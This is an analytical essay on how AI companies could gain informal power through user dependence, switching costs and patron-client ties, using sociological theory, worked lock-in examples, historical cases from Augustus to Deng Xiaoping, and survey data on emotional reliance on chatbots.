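# How AI providers could gain power through dependence, lock-in and informal ties

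## What is power without office, and when does dependence create it?

Informal power is the ability to get others to comply without a recognised right to command them. The owner of the only houses near a mine has it over the miners, and a press magnate whom ministers are reluctant to offend has it over them. Formal authority, such as that of a judge or a tax inspector, is the recognised right to give orders that comes with an office, a law or a contract. Sociologists and political scientists learned much of what they know about informal power by studying banks, trading states, landlords and party bosses. The same ideas are relevant to companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI), now that people, firms and governments rely on these companies for daily work.

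An AI provider is a company that trains or runs an AI model and controls others' access to it. Most people use the model through an assistant, a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Firms often use an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to the provider's computers and receive answers. Many assistants also have stored memory, a record of earlier conversations and preferences that shapes later answers. The provider can change the model, raise the price or close an account. A dependant is a person, firm, researcher or government body that relies on a provider for something it cannot easily get elsewhere.

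Such reliance can turn into power by three routes. The first is personal dependence, where someone leans on an assistant for advice, company or work until it becomes hard to do without. The second is lock-in, where switching costs keep a user with one provider when they would otherwise prefer a rival. Switching costs are everything a user loses or spends in moving between providers. The third is informal ties, which are the favours, jobs, investments and early access that pass between a provider and the officials, researchers or firms around it. These ties can come to resemble those between patron and client, a lasting exchange in which the stronger party gives help or protection and the weaker gives loyalty or service. Political scientists call the exchange of goods or services for political support clientelism.

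Even without a coup, this could lead to power concentration, a state in which a few people can make important decisions for many with no effective check.

Some writers attribute power to AI systems themselves. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats certain AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. This view makes it easy to overlook that, for now, a company can alter the system or withdraw it from a particular customer.

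Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration in each layer of the AI industry with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. Usage of the most advanced models, shared among a dozen providers, scored about 1,150, well under the 1,800 at which American competition agencies call a market highly concentrated. But the providers themselves depend on much more concentrated industries further up the supply chain. Advanced chip packaging scored 8,100, and the machines that print leading-edge chips scored the full 10,000 because one company makes them.

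A score of 1,150 is decent evidence that no single AI company has power over the whole public. It is much weaker evidence about how much any particular customer depends on its provider. A firm that has spent two years building its software around one provider is far more dependent than a newcomer choosing among a dozen, even though both are in the same market with the same score.

### Weber's bank

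The German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that one party to a social relationship can carry out its own will despite resistance, whatever the basis of that probability. He found this concept too broad to be useful, because almost any personal quality or circumstance can put someone in a position to get their way. He therefore defined a narrower concept, domination, as the probability that particular people will obey a command. He contrasted two opposite types of domination in a passage reproduced in lecture slides by the sociologist Anna Schwarz. Domination by authority rests on a right to obedience that exists independently of anyone's interests, while domination through a constellation of interests rests on the parties' situation, above all on a monopoly.

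Weber's example was a large bank with a dominant share of the credit market, which lets it set its lending terms. Borrowers accept those terms out of self-interest, because they need the money. The bank claims no right to their obedience and they have no duty to obey it, but it still gets much of what it wants through contracts they sign freely.

Weber also described how power based on market position can turn into formal authority. A bank may require, as a condition of a loan, that one of its own people join the borrower's board, which then gives orders that the managers have a duty to obey. Weber also noticed that people may find the power of a market position more oppressive than an official's, because no rules set out its limits as they do for what an official may demand of subordinates.

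An AI provider has some formal authority over its customers and some informal power. The formal authority is limited and contractual, since customers who sign the terms of use agree not to make certain requests. But suppose the provider tells a customer that it would welcome favourable testimony to a parliamentary committee. The contract doesn't require the customer to testify, so whether it does depends on what it could lose by refusing.

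### Emerson's rule

The American sociologist Richard Emerson built a theory around that loss in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He argued that power belongs to the relation between people. The same person may dominate one neighbour and defer to another, so "X has power" means nothing until we say over whom. He complained that researchers instead treated power as a personal trait, like height, and ranked a town's residents by it.

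His rule is short. The power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

B depends more on A the more B wants what A controls, and less the more easily B can get it elsewhere. That ease takes into account the difficulty of using the alternatives, so switching costs have been part of the theory from the start. For example, an employee with other job offers nearby depends less on their current employer than one whose other offers would require moving house.

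Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. This power can exist for years without showing, since it appears only when A asks for something B would rather refuse. It can also extend beyond the area where the dependence arose. In Emerson's example, a person is drawn into crime by someone they depend on for love and respect. By the same logic, a firm that needs an AI provider for its programming work might give way to the provider on something unrelated to programming.

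B also has power over A to the extent that A depends on B, and the difference between A's power over B and B's power over A is the power advantage. When the two depend on each other equally, each still has power over the other. For example, if a government runs its offices on a provider's model and the provider relies equally on that government's contracts for its income, neither dominates, but each could do the other serious harm and so has good reason to be careful.

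Where the relation is lopsided, Emerson derived exactly four changes that would bring it back towards balance. With the provider as the stronger party and a customer firm as the weaker, they look like this:

- The firm comes to want the service less. It might keep AI out of its essential work, or drop the project that needed it.
- The firm finds other sources. Multi-homing, which means using several competing providers at once, is the obvious way to do so.
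- The provider comes to want more from the firm. Emerson had status chiefly in mind, because prestige costs the giver little and the receiver values it highly. A famous hospital that lets a provider name it as a customer has something of this kind to trade.
- The provider loses its alternatives to the firm. This happens when customers band together and bargain as one, as workers do in a union.

Emerson carefully distinguished between finding other sources and banding together as remedies for dependence. He imagined many house builders who all borrow from a single loan agency. If a second agency opens, the first loses some of its power over the builders. If the builders instead form an association, they still need the agency just as much, but they gain power over it. Competition policy mostly affects what alternatives people have, so it does little for those who have only one good source and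 no say in how that source treats them.

Emerson also described "cost reduction", in which the weaker party changes its own values until the stronger party's demands no longer hurt. This eases the pain of one demand but leaves the weaker party just as dependent, and so exposed to the next demand. For example, a user may stop minding what an assistant's provider does with private conversations, but the provider still has as much power over that user as before.

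Emerson's rule is partly true by construction. He took the equation as a premise, and because power in his sense may go unused, a single relationship in which no one visibly uses power can't refute it. He also didn't specify exactly how wanting and availability combine, so the rule can rank relationships but not measure them. Its predictions can be tested, however. Emerson reported two experiments in which people conformed more to a group when they had more invested in it, and less when other groups accepted them, as the theory predicts. But the experiments studied small groups, which are very different from a software contract.

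### Trade between unequal states

The economist Albert Hirschman had already found the same pattern between countries, in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Akimitsu condenses his idea: a large state steers commerce towards smaller partners and then exploits the dependence it has created. (The index that Akimitsu uses is partly Hirschman's invention and dates from the same year.)

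A state gains little by threatening to stop trading with another if both would suffer equally. The threat carries more weight when a small country sells most of its harvest to a large neighbour for which these purchases matter little. Hirschman's main case was Germany in the 1930s, which became the chief customer of Bulgaria and several other countries of south-eastern Europe while each of them accounted for only a small part of German trade. A break would have inconvenienced Germany somewhat, but it would have left Bulgaria searching a depressed world market for new buyers of goods it had grown with Germany in mind. The large state's influence therefore depends on how much its partner gains from the trade and on how long and painful the search for a replacement would be. These are Emerson's two variables, which Hirschman worked out seventeen years before Emerson's paper.

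Hirschman added that the dependence came about through good terms, which Emerson's equation leaves out. Germany was willing to pay well for farm produce, and the better the terms, the more its trading partner had to lose. Growers and exporters who lived off the trade then had their own reasons to press their government to stay friendly with Germany, so the large state gained advocates inside the small one without appointing any. Companies have a rough counterpart in platform power, the political influence a company has because officials fear angering the consumers who rely on it.

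The comparison also explains why a provider's bill is a poor guide to its power. Akimitsu points out that a more expensive input barely changes the price of a product when the input is a small share of its cost, and that the danger in a chokepoint is losing the input altogether. He is writing about chips and minerals, but the same applies to a firm that spends one per cent of its budget on an AI service and cannot serve its customers without it. If the provider doubled its price, the firm's spending would rise by only one per cent, but the firm would have to stop working if the provider cut off the service.

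The analogy has limits. Germany had an army and a government that could direct all its foreign trade toward a political end, whereas an AI provider has shareholders who want revenue, competitors who want its customers, and governments that can change the law.

### How much can a provider ask for?

In an invented example, a firm gets a net benefit of 100 a month from its provider, which is the value of the service minus its price. A rival would give it 90. Switching would cost 60 in staff time and rewritten software, or 5 a month over a year, leaving the firm with 85 a month for that year. The provider can therefore worsen its terms by up to 15 a month before the firm would be better off leaving.

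Now let the rival be further behind, so that the gap is 30, and let moving cost 20 a month.

| | Close rival, cheap move | Distant rival, costly move |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit from the present provider | 100 | 100 |
| Benefit from the rival | 90 | 70 |
| Monthly cost of moving | 5 | 20 |
| What the firm has if it moves | 85 | 50 |
| Room to worsen terms | 15 | 50 |

A provider's room to worsen a firm's deal before the firm would do better to leave equals the quality gap between the provider and the next-best alternative, plus the cost of moving. The provider could use that room to raise the price, supply a slower model, or ask for a favour the firm would rather not do, as long as the burden of the favour stays within that limit.

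It also shows that lock-in begins later than people often suppose. At first, the firm in the left-hand column stays because its provider is better, and the provider is still the better choice if it worsens its terms by 8. Only if terms worsen by between 10 and 15 would the firm prefer the rival but stay because of the cost of moving. In the right-hand column, that range is 30 to 50. Even with no switching costs, a provider with a better product can worsen its terms somewhat without losing the customer, but only while its product remains better.

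The figures are sensitive to assumptions. If a firm expects to stay with the rival for two years, it can spread the 60 over twenty-four months, which lowers the room in the left-hand column to 12.50. If the rival offers to pay for the move, the room falls to 10. Whether real moving costs are closer to 5 or to 20 would have to be measured.

Suppose that the provider has 10,000 customers like the one in the left-hand column and has just raised everyone's price by 12, so that it now earns 40 a month from each. The firm gets 88 a month by staying and 85 by leaving. If the firm threatens to leave, the provider risks losing 40 a month, whereas cancelling the increase for everyone would lose it 120,000 a month. The provider might offer the firm a private discount if it believed the threat. But the firm would lose 3 a month by leaving, and the provider can work this out, so it has little reason to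 believe the threat.

If more than 3,000 customers threaten to leave together, the provider would lose more than 120,000 by holding out, so cancelling the price rise is cheaper. Acting together also improves each customer's odds, since a firm threatening alone has almost no chance of success. A customer loses 3 a month if the threat fails and it has to leave, and regains 12 if the provider gives way, so joining is worthwhile if the chance of success is better than one in five.

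The same gamble looks much worse for customers in the right-hand column. Leaving would take them from 88 to 50, a loss of 38 against a possible gain of 12, so they would need a better than three in four chance of success. Deep dependence thus weakens the threat to leave together as well as the threat to leave alone, and it does so where customers most need the joint threat. Collective action also has its usual free-rider problem, since a customer who doesn't join still gets the old price back if the others succeed.

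### Power that nobody uses

A provider with room of 50 may never use any of it, because its managers are decent or care about their reputation with future customers. Is anything wrong in that case?

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that one person can dominate another without ever interfering. His standard example is a slave with a kindly master. The master leaves the slave to do as he likes, but the slave still acts only with the master's permission. He has to watch the master's mood, because his good fortune lasts only as long as the mood does. For Pettit, this is domination because the master can interfere at will. Frank Lovett, in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), turns this idea into conditions that can be checked. People are dominated to the extent that they depend on a relationship in which someone else has more power and can use it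 arbitrarily, meaning without effective rules or procedures to constrain it. Lovett measures dependence by how much people would lose by leaving, which is close to the bottom row of the table.

The objection is that this view condemns far too much. A patient on the operating table depends completely on the surgeon, small children depend on their parents, a village may depend on its one excellent baker, and most adults have a friend who knows enough to ruin them. The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that probable interference limits people's freedom, while interference that everyone knows is unlikely barely reduces it. On their view, the kindly master is dangerous because masters so often turn out to be unkind, but a friend who knows a secret usually isn't dangerous.

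Defenders of the theory can answer part of this. The surgeon faces courts, colleagues and a licensing body, and parents can lose custody, so neither has unchecked discretion. The friend and the baker are harder to explain. Lovett's version handles them better than Pettit's because it makes domination a matter of degree. The baker's customers can bake or drive to the next village, and the baker can withhold only bread. Treating domination as a matter of degree also seems the right way to apply the idea to AI providers. A provider that can close an account without notice, reason or appeal has considerable discretion over a firm that would lose 50 a month by leaving, and fairly little over one that would lose 15. Contract terms with a notice period, or a court willing to enforce them, reduce that discretion even if the firm remains just as dependent.

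Weber faced a similar problem. He thought that domination in the broad sense would apply in drawing rooms and lecture halls as well as markets, so for his own purposes he used the word only for authority. One can accept his usage and still ask who could be made to do what.

### Growth without a plan

Emerson gave an example of someone gaining power without seeking it. Two children are each other's only playmates, and they take turns. Then a third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends one of them, who now has a choice of company while the other does not. Emerson expected that the child with two friends would slowly come to dominate the child with one, without either of them understanding what had happened. The lonelier child says yes more often, the other learns that asking works, and both grow used to it.

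The numbers in the table can change in the same way. Suppose the firm in the left-hand column lets its staff build up two years of stored memory with its provider because the answers get better. Moving now costs 20 a month instead of 5, so the provider's room has doubled from 15 to 30. The engineers who designed the memory feature may have wanted only to make the product more useful. If a rival then falls behind or closes, the room widens again, whether or not the provider's managers notice.

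Intentions matter later, when someone at the provider wants something and finds that customers don't refuse. The room can also shrink, whatever the provider had planned to do with it. If a competitor catches up to 98 and offers a tool for transferring the stored memory, so that moving costs 5 again, the room falls to 7.

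## How have people ruled through personal ties rather than office?

Emerson's equation shows where power lies but not how people use it. Five careers help explain how they do: those of a Roman emperor, a Florentine banker, a New York party boss, a Wall Street financier and a retired Chinese leader. Each man got people to do far more than his offices entitled him to demand. For each man, the questions are what he controlled, why the people who relied on him could neither leave nor band together, how their reliance turned into obedience, and what limited or ended that obedience.

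### Augustus

Rome in the last century BC had no police force, no public prosecutors and little public relief apart from cheap or free grain. A citizen in trouble went to a patron, a richer man who could lend him money, speak for him in court or recommend him for a post. In return the client called at the patron's house in the morning, walked with him in public and backed his friends at elections. Freed slaves owed their former masters certain duties by law, but most other clients served out of custom and gratitude. The historian Andrew Wallace-Hadrill, in *Patronage in Ancient Society* (1989), argued that patrons had power over their clients because they could not help everyone who asked. Clients kept trying to please them in the hope that their turn would come.

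A client could have several patrons, and rival nobles competed for followers. Augustus ended most of that competition by winning the civil wars. His own record of his life, *Monumentum Ancyranum (Res Gestae Divi Augusti)*, opens with the army he raised at nineteen on his own initiative and at his own expense. After he defeated Mark Antony in 31 BC, he had the wealth of Egypt and the loyalty of the soldiers, and nobody else could afford favours on his scale. By his own account, he spent about 600 million sesterces on Italian farmland for his veterans, at a time when a legionary earned 900 a year. Ambitious senators had no comparable patron left to approach, and they risked execution if they plotted together.

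People did what Augustus wanted even where he had no legal right to require it. In 2 BC he sent his daughter Julia a notice of divorce in the name of her husband, his stepson Tiberius, who was living on Rhodes and learned of it afterwards. Tiberius was an adult, so Augustus couldn't have been acting as his legal guardian, and *Reconsidering the Auctoritas of Augustus* (2013) treats the episode as a case of moral authority.

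In chapter 34 of the *Res Gestae*, Augustus claimed that after 27 BC he exceeded everyone in *auctoritas*, or influence, but had no more *potestas*, or official power, than his colleagues in each magistracy. In *A Note on Res Gestae Divi Augusti, 34, 3* (1952), the classicist F. E. Adcock considered the Latin beyond serious doubt, but scholars still disagree about what the sentence refers to.

The claim is roughly true of the consulship, since the two consuls had equal powers. But from 27 BC Augustus also commanded the provinces where most of the legions were stationed. From 23 BC he had the powers of a tribune without being one, which let him veto public business and propose laws, and his military command outranked that of other governors. He shared some of these powers at times with Agrippa and later with Tiberius, but nobody else held all of them, so comparing one magistracy at a time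 misses his combined power.

*Reconsidering the Auctoritas of Augustus* goes further and doubts that Augustus was describing the basis of his rule at all. No other ancient source repeats the idea, and the sentence may allude to a single event, probably his becoming the first name on the Senate's roll in 28 BC. The article also quotes the historian John Scheid, who holds that Romans always connected *auctoritas* with real institutional power, along with the emperor's clients and fortune. The chronology supports Scheid. In 44 BC Cicero wrote that the young Octavian, as Augustus was then called, had plenty of spirit but too little *auctoritas*, which he went on to acquire along with armies and offices.

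The Senate's pride limited Augustus more than any rival did, so he let senators keep their titles and careers. He also didn't trust his influence to pass to an heir by itself. Before he died in AD 14, he made sure that Tiberius already had the tribune's powers and a military command equal to his own.

### Cosimo de' Medici

Cosimo de' Medici (1389–1464) steered the republic of Florence for thirty years, although the city drew its leading officials by lot for two-month terms. He headed the government for only three of those terms. But he controlled a bank and, through his family's marriages and business dealings, access to the rest of the elite.

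In the 1420s, wars with Milan and Lucca brought Florentines taxes heavy enough to ruin families, and neighbours decided each other's assessments. In a letter discussed in *Patronage, Citizenship, and the Stalled Emergence of the Modern State* (2005), a man of good family but modest means asks a richer neighbour to use his inside position to keep the tax bill down.

To find out who followed the Medici and why, Padgett and Ansell (1993), in *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, identified 215 politically elite families and coded the ties among 92 of them that the historian Dale Kent had recorded in *The Rise of the Medici* (1978). They coded nine kinds of tie: marriage, trade, business partnership, bank employment, property, patronage, personal loans, friendship, and bonds posted to guarantee an exile's good behaviour. Using only the marriage and economic ties, they grouped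 families that had similar connections to families outside the group, then checked which party each group had joined.

Wealth explained almost nothing about which side a family joined. The median family in the Medici party had 20,874 florins, and the median family among its opponents, whom historians call the oligarchs, had 21,053. A family's place in the network explained much more. In the groups that depended on the Medici for their connections, 93 per cent of families joined the Medici party. Among families elsewhere that took a side, 82 per cent joined the oligarchs.

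Padgett and Ansell found that members of the Medici party had ties to the Medici but very few to each other, and reached the rest of the elite mainly through the Medici. The families that married Medici had typically married into only two other families in the data, compared with 4.5 and 6.5 for the marriage partners of two comparison groups of leading oligarchs.

Medici supporters had reason to build ties among themselves, since they could not have resisted the family otherwise, but differences in status and location made this difficult. The Medici married into old patrician families from other parts of the city and did business with newly risen families in their own quarter. Only 14 per cent of their marriages were in that quarter, compared with 59 per cent of their economic ties. The old families looked down on the new ones and rarely met them.

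Their enemies had caused much of the separation between them. After a revolt of wool workers in 1378, the families who came back to power refused to marry patricians who had sided with the rebels. Later they abolished the religious brotherhoods in which the new families had begun to organise. Padgett and Ansell conclude that Cosimo did not design the party and understood its potential only late.

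Doing people favours was not enough to make them followers. Elite Florentines helped one another with taxes, jobs and court cases almost regardless of party, and marriage and business ties followed party lines more closely than patronage ties did. Help seems to have produced obedience mainly where the helper was also the recipient's only means of access.

Cosimo's manner suited this position. He almost never gave a speech, and he ended meetings with petitioners by promising little more than "Yes my son, I shall look into that". Padgett and Ansell call this style robust action. Each move can serve several purposes, so nobody can pin down the aim, and the person keeps his options open while others commit themselves. Because requests came to Cosimo and he seldom stated a wish, his followers had to guess what he wanted and do it. This interpretation is attractive but hard to test, since he might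 have kept quiet whether or not he had a secret plan. Padgett and Ansell believe that he had no plan to take over the state until very late, but they leave open whether he intended the advantages that his silence brought him.

This was clearest in September 1434, when Cosimo was in exile in Venice. Rinaldo degli Albizzi, who led the oligarchs, told his supporters to gather with their troops and seize the city hall. Only some came, and they consulted each other, hesitated and drifted off, while the Medici's supporters turned out promptly to defend the government. The oligarchs were closely tied to one another and many near-equals among them had a claim to lead, so every family heard conflicting advice. Customers who want to bargain together, as in the earlier example of a joint threat to leave, would therefore need a way to reach a decision as well as contact with one another.

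The data over-represent families active in the factions. Kent also identified Medici partisans mainly from letters to and from the Medici, so she may have missed sympathisers who didn't deal with the family directly. That could make the network look more centred on the Medici than it was.

The Medici faced challenges in 1465–6 and 1478 and fell in 1494, according to Reviews in History's *A History of Florence, 1200-1575*. The first challenge fits poorly with the network account, because Luca Pitti, Agnolo Acciaiuoli and Dietisalvi Neroni came from families in Padgett and Ansell's Medici groups, yet combined against Cosimo's son Piero within two years of Cosimo's death. So isolated followers can join forces once the man at the centre is gone. Cosimo had also had cruder means of control. After 1434 his side exiled its enemies and, as the historian Nicolai Rubinstein showed in *The Government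 of Florence under the Medici* (1966), arranged for friendly officials to choose whose names went into the bags for the lottery.

### Tammany Hall

Florence's patrons dealt with a few hundred families. Tammany Hall, the Democratic Party organisation that dominated New York City for much of the time between the 1850s and the 1930s, did something similar for hundreds of thousands of voters. George Washington Plunkitt led it in one West Side district. *Plunkitt of Tammany Hall* (1905) records talks in which he described his methods, taken down by the journalist William Riordon at a courthouse shoeshine stand. Plunkitt was boasting, so the book is better evidence of how the organisation worked than of how well it worked. Teaching American History's online introduction to the book defines a political machine as a party organisation, under a boss or small group, with enough votes to keep control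 of a city, county or state.

Jobs were the most valuable thing a district leader could give. He also gave immediate help, with no forms to fill in. On one day that Riordon recorded, Plunkitt bailed out a saloon-keeper at two in the morning and found rooms and clothes for families who had lost their homes in a fire. At the police court he got four drunks released by speaking to the judge and paid the fines of two more. He paid a poor family's rent, then spent nearly three hours finding or saving jobs for four men. In the evening his captains brought him lists of the voters in their areas, with notes on who was in need and how to win them over.

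A family on the street that night could not wait the month or two that, by Plunkitt's account, charities would take to investigate. People divided by language and religion also found it hard to band together. Plunkitt attended the funerals of an Italian and a Jewish constituent on the same afternoon, and sat at the front in the church and the synagogue. He knew both communities, many of whose members had little reason to know each other.

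But these voters were less trapped than Cosimo's followers, because would-be leaders competed for their support. When Patrick Divver and Thomas Foley both sought to lead the Second District, each posted a man at the City Hall marriage bureau to be the first to give Italian couples a present. After one death, both brought an undertaker to the same tenement. Voters gained from this rivalry, but both men belonged to Tammany, so it kept the district whichever of them won.

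Plunkitt found hotel rooms for families whose homes had burned, and said he never asked which party they supported. He counted on their gratitude to win their votes, and could not easily check how they voted because New York had introduced an official secret ballot in 1890. City employees had a stronger reason to be loyal, because a new administration might dismiss them. Plunkitt in turn depended on the leaders above him. He entered politics by promising a district leader two votes, his cousin's and his own. By the time he had sixty followers, the leader was offering him jobs for his friends. The statistical studies of vote buying discussed later address how many votes such favours win.

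Political machines never had enough jobs to hand out. The political scientist Steven Erie argued in *Rainbow's End* (1988) that Irish-American machines rationed jobs and favoured their established Irish supporters over newer immigrants. Plunkitt complained that civil service examinations put all but a few hundred of the city's ten thousand good posts out of reach. The state legislature also gave farmers from up the Hudson a dock in his district despite his furious objections. Voters voted Tammany out of City Hall in 1901, and Plunkitt lost his own seat in the State Senate in 1904.

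Tammany itself recovered under Charles Murphy, who led it from 1902 until his death in 1924. The only public office he ever held was dock commissioner. He didn't need to hold office himself because mayors, judges and department heads owed their careers to Tammany.

### J. P. Morgan

While Plunkitt was handing out rent money, New York's banks were coming to rely on John Pierpont Morgan. The United States had no central bank in 1907, so no public body was ready to lend to a sound bank that had run short of cash. Trust companies were especially vulnerable because they took deposits as banks did but kept smaller reserves, and most were outside the Clearing House, the association through which the city's banks helped each other in a crisis.

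In October 1907 some speculators tried and failed to corner the shares of a copper company. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money from the Knickerbocker Trust, whose president had links to the group. J. P. Morgan's advisers could not establish in time that the trust was solvent. He declined to rescue it, and it stopped paying out on 22 October. The next day he judged the Trust Company of America sound, and bankers lent to it. On 24 October the president of the Stock Exchange told him that brokers could not borrow and that trading would have to stop early. Morgan summoned the heads of the leading banks and raised roughly $25 million that afternoon.

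Much of this money belonged to other people, and the Treasury had put some $25 million into New York's banks. Morgan contributed his judgement about who deserved saving, which others trusted enough to act on. The trust companies could not easily organise their own rescue, because all would be safer if all lent, but any one that lent alone would weaken itself. On the night of 2 November Morgan gathered their presidents in his library and locked the doors. Robert Bruner and Sean Carr describe in *The Panic of 1907* (2007) how he kept them there until nearly five in the morning, when they agreed to put up another $25 million for the weaker firms. The presidents had no duty to obey him, but if they refused, they might face the next run without his help, and everyone would know who had refused.

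In this case the people who depended on Morgan did act together, and he organised them. They were probably better off as a result, and so was he. As part of the settlement, United States Steel, a company he had put together, bought a major competitor cheaply. Morgan needed someone with formal authority to allow the purchase, so he sent two of the company's leaders to Washington to make sure that President Theodore Roosevelt would not oppose it under the competition laws.

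A House subcommittee under Arsène Pujo investigated how far such influence went in ordinary times. It reported in 1913 that the partners of Morgan's firm and the directors of four large New York banks and trust companies close to it together held 341 directorships in 112 corporations. Those corporations had total resources or capitalisation of $22.2 billion. Of the directorships, 118 were in banks and trust companies and 105 in railways and other transport businesses.

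These numbers measure contact rather than control. One director can't command a board, and some of the people counted were industrialists who sat on a bank's board because the bank wanted their business. Morgan told the committee that he did not have the slightest power over any industry, which is hard to believe given what Weber had noticed about lenders who put their own people on borrowers' boards. The economist Bradford DeLong estimated in 1991 that having a Morgan partner on the board raised the value of a company's shares by about 30 per cent. Investors may have valued the supervision, or they may have expected Morgan's companies not to compete very hard with one another. DeLong's estimate doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

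Morgan died in March 1913. Congress created the Federal Reserve that December and restricted shared directorships the following year.

### Deng Xiaoping

Deng Xiaoping comes closest to ruling with no office, though only for a few years. At the height of his power in the 1980s, he was neither China's head of state nor the Communist Party's general secretary. He left the party's top committee in 1987 but kept the chairmanship of the commission that commands the army. The leadership privately decided to keep referring the most important questions to him, which Zhao Ziyang, then general secretary, revealed to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in May 1989. Deng gave up his last military post in March 1990.

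For a while Deng's influence seemed to be fading. After the army crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, leaders who distrusted markets gained ground, with support from Chen Yun, another veteran of the revolution. Early in 1991 a Shanghai newspaper printed articles that drew on Deng's views to argue for faster reform, and publications in Beijing attacked the articles.

In January 1992, aged 87, Deng Xiaoping travelled south by train, officially on a family holiday. He told officials along the way that leaders who would not reform should step down. Beijing's main newspapers did not report the trip at first, but local officials and the Hong Kong press spread the news, and senior generals declared their support. Jiang Zemin, the general secretary, came round to Deng's view within weeks. The party circulated Deng's remarks to its members, and its congress that October adopted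 the goal of a "socialist market economy". Ezra Vogel describes these events in *Deng Xiaoping and the Transformation of China* (2011).

Deng had power over people's careers. He had served with or promoted many of the generals, and Jiang, who had no military background, owed his position to Deng and the other veterans. An official who lost favour could not move to a rival party, and the ban on factions made it dangerous to organise support against a senior figure. Jiang's two predecessors as general secretary, Hu Yaobang and Zhao, had lost the post in 1987 and 1989 after Deng turned against them. Jiang knew this, so he did not need an order to follow Deng's wishes.

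Old age ended Deng's informal power. He made his last public appearance in 1994 and died in 1997, and nobody inherited his role as the retired leader everyone consulted. Jiang built his own following through the formal posts Deng had helped him get.

### What the cases have in common

In all five cases, people needed something urgently and had few other ways of getting it. A trust company in November 1907 needed cash by Monday, and a Florentine facing a ruinous tax bill needed a friend among the assessors. Urgency matters because it leaves people with fewer alternatives. In a normal month, the trust company could have turned to plenty of other lenders in New York.

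The dependants also found it hard to act together without the man they depended on. The Medici's supporters had few ties to each other, and Plunkitt's voters lived in separate communities. Deng's officials knew each other well but could not safely organise, and the trust companies each wanted somebody else to lend first. Most of an AI provider's customers are also strangers to each other but, unlike Deng's officials, they are free to organise.

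Except for Morgan, who named exact sums, these men also tended not to say what they wanted in return for their help. People who accepted a favour didn't know what would count as repayment or when the request would come, so they couldn't free themselves as a borrower can by repaying a loan. That uncertainty encouraged them to anticipate what the patron wanted, and it let him deny having asked for anything.

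These careers are a biased sample, because historians write mostly about people who succeeded. The Alberti family were the pope's bankers before the Medici and were extremely rich, but the oligarchs still banished them, so a great bank was not enough to secure power. To learn how often dependence turns into rule, we would have to study everyone who held a similar position, including those who gained nothing from it. Padgett and Ansell's comparison of the Medici with other leading families partly does this for Florence, but no similar study covers all five cases.

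Most of these men also drew on offices, law or force. Augustus had legions, Cosimo's party exiled its opponents, Tammany had friends who were judges, and the army had used force for Deng in 1989. Morgan, who had the least of this kind of support, was the one who had to ask a president's permission. Personal ties mostly gave these men influence over officials, who then supplied the orders, contracts or soldiers. A company that wanted this kind of power would need officials willing to act for it, and would keep that power only while they remained willing.

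## How dependent do people become on AI systems?

Augustus and the others had power over people who needed something badly and could get it from hardly anyone else. To judge whether AI providers could gain power the same way, we need to know what people rely on AI for and whether a rival's product could replace it. Some people rely on AI emotionally, turning to a chatbot for company or comfort. Some rely on its judgement and let it decide what they should think or do. Others rely on it for tasks they can no longer do well themselves or never learned to do.

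Someone can depend heavily on AI in any of these ways without depending on a particular company. A student who can't write an essay without a chatbot, but doesn't mind which one, depends on the industry. One provider has power over that student only if its rivals are worse, unavailable, or hard or expensive to switch to. Most researchers have measured how much people want AI, which is half of Emerson's rule, but few have measured how easily people could get the same thing from another company.

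### How many people turn to AI for comfort?

Estimates of how often people use AI for emotional support differ widely. The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* (2025) reported that, of about 1,058 people in 70 countries, 42.8 per cent used AI for emotional support or personal problems at least once a week and 15 per cent did so daily. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed a sample of 2,028 British adults matched to the census. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8 per cent did so weekly and 4 per cent daily.

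Part of the gap probably comes from how the questions were worded, since "personal problems" covers a lot of ordinary advice. The global survey also had only about fifteen people per country, too few to represent any country's population. The British figure is more reliable for a whole population, but it applies only to Britain. Most of the British users who sought comfort from AI went to general assistants such as ChatGPT, and few used apps made for companionship.

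People can seek comfort from an AI system every week and still be able to stop. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.03 per cent of messages, showed signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment". The company was looking for people who seemed attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, obligations or wellbeing. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and the technology newsletter Platformer calculated that 0.15 per cent of them was about 1.2 million people.

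The estimate could be too high or too low. OpenAI warned that its detection system produces false alarms, which can greatly inflate an estimate of something rare. If the system wrongly flagged just one user in a thousand, those mistakes would make up two-thirds of the 0.15 per cent. The system also misses attached users whose messages don't reveal their attachment, and there may be many of them. The estimate covers a single week, so the number over a year would be higher.

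Most use of chatbots is practical. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues with OpenAI, classified about 1.9 per cent of messages as concerning relationships or personal reflection and 0.4 per cent as games or role play. The typical user's reliance on ChatGPT is therefore more like reliance on a search engine than on a friend. This is compatible with the surveys, because someone who talks to ChatGPT about a bad day may send it many more messages about spreadsheets.

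Many of those who do form a bond say it helps them. Marita Skjuve and colleagues interviewed 18 users of Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or partner, and found that the relationships could be rewarding and improve users' sense of wellbeing. The interviewees had stayed with the app long enough to discuss it, so they are not a fair sample of everyone who tried it. Still, a benefit doesn't count against dependence, since in Hirschman's account of trade, the small country's gains were what it stood to lose if the trade stopped.

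### Do chatbots make people attached?

A survey can't show whether chatbots make people dependent or whether lonely people seek out chatbots. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial that a team from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran to learn more. The team asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to type or speak, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal subjects or anything they liked.

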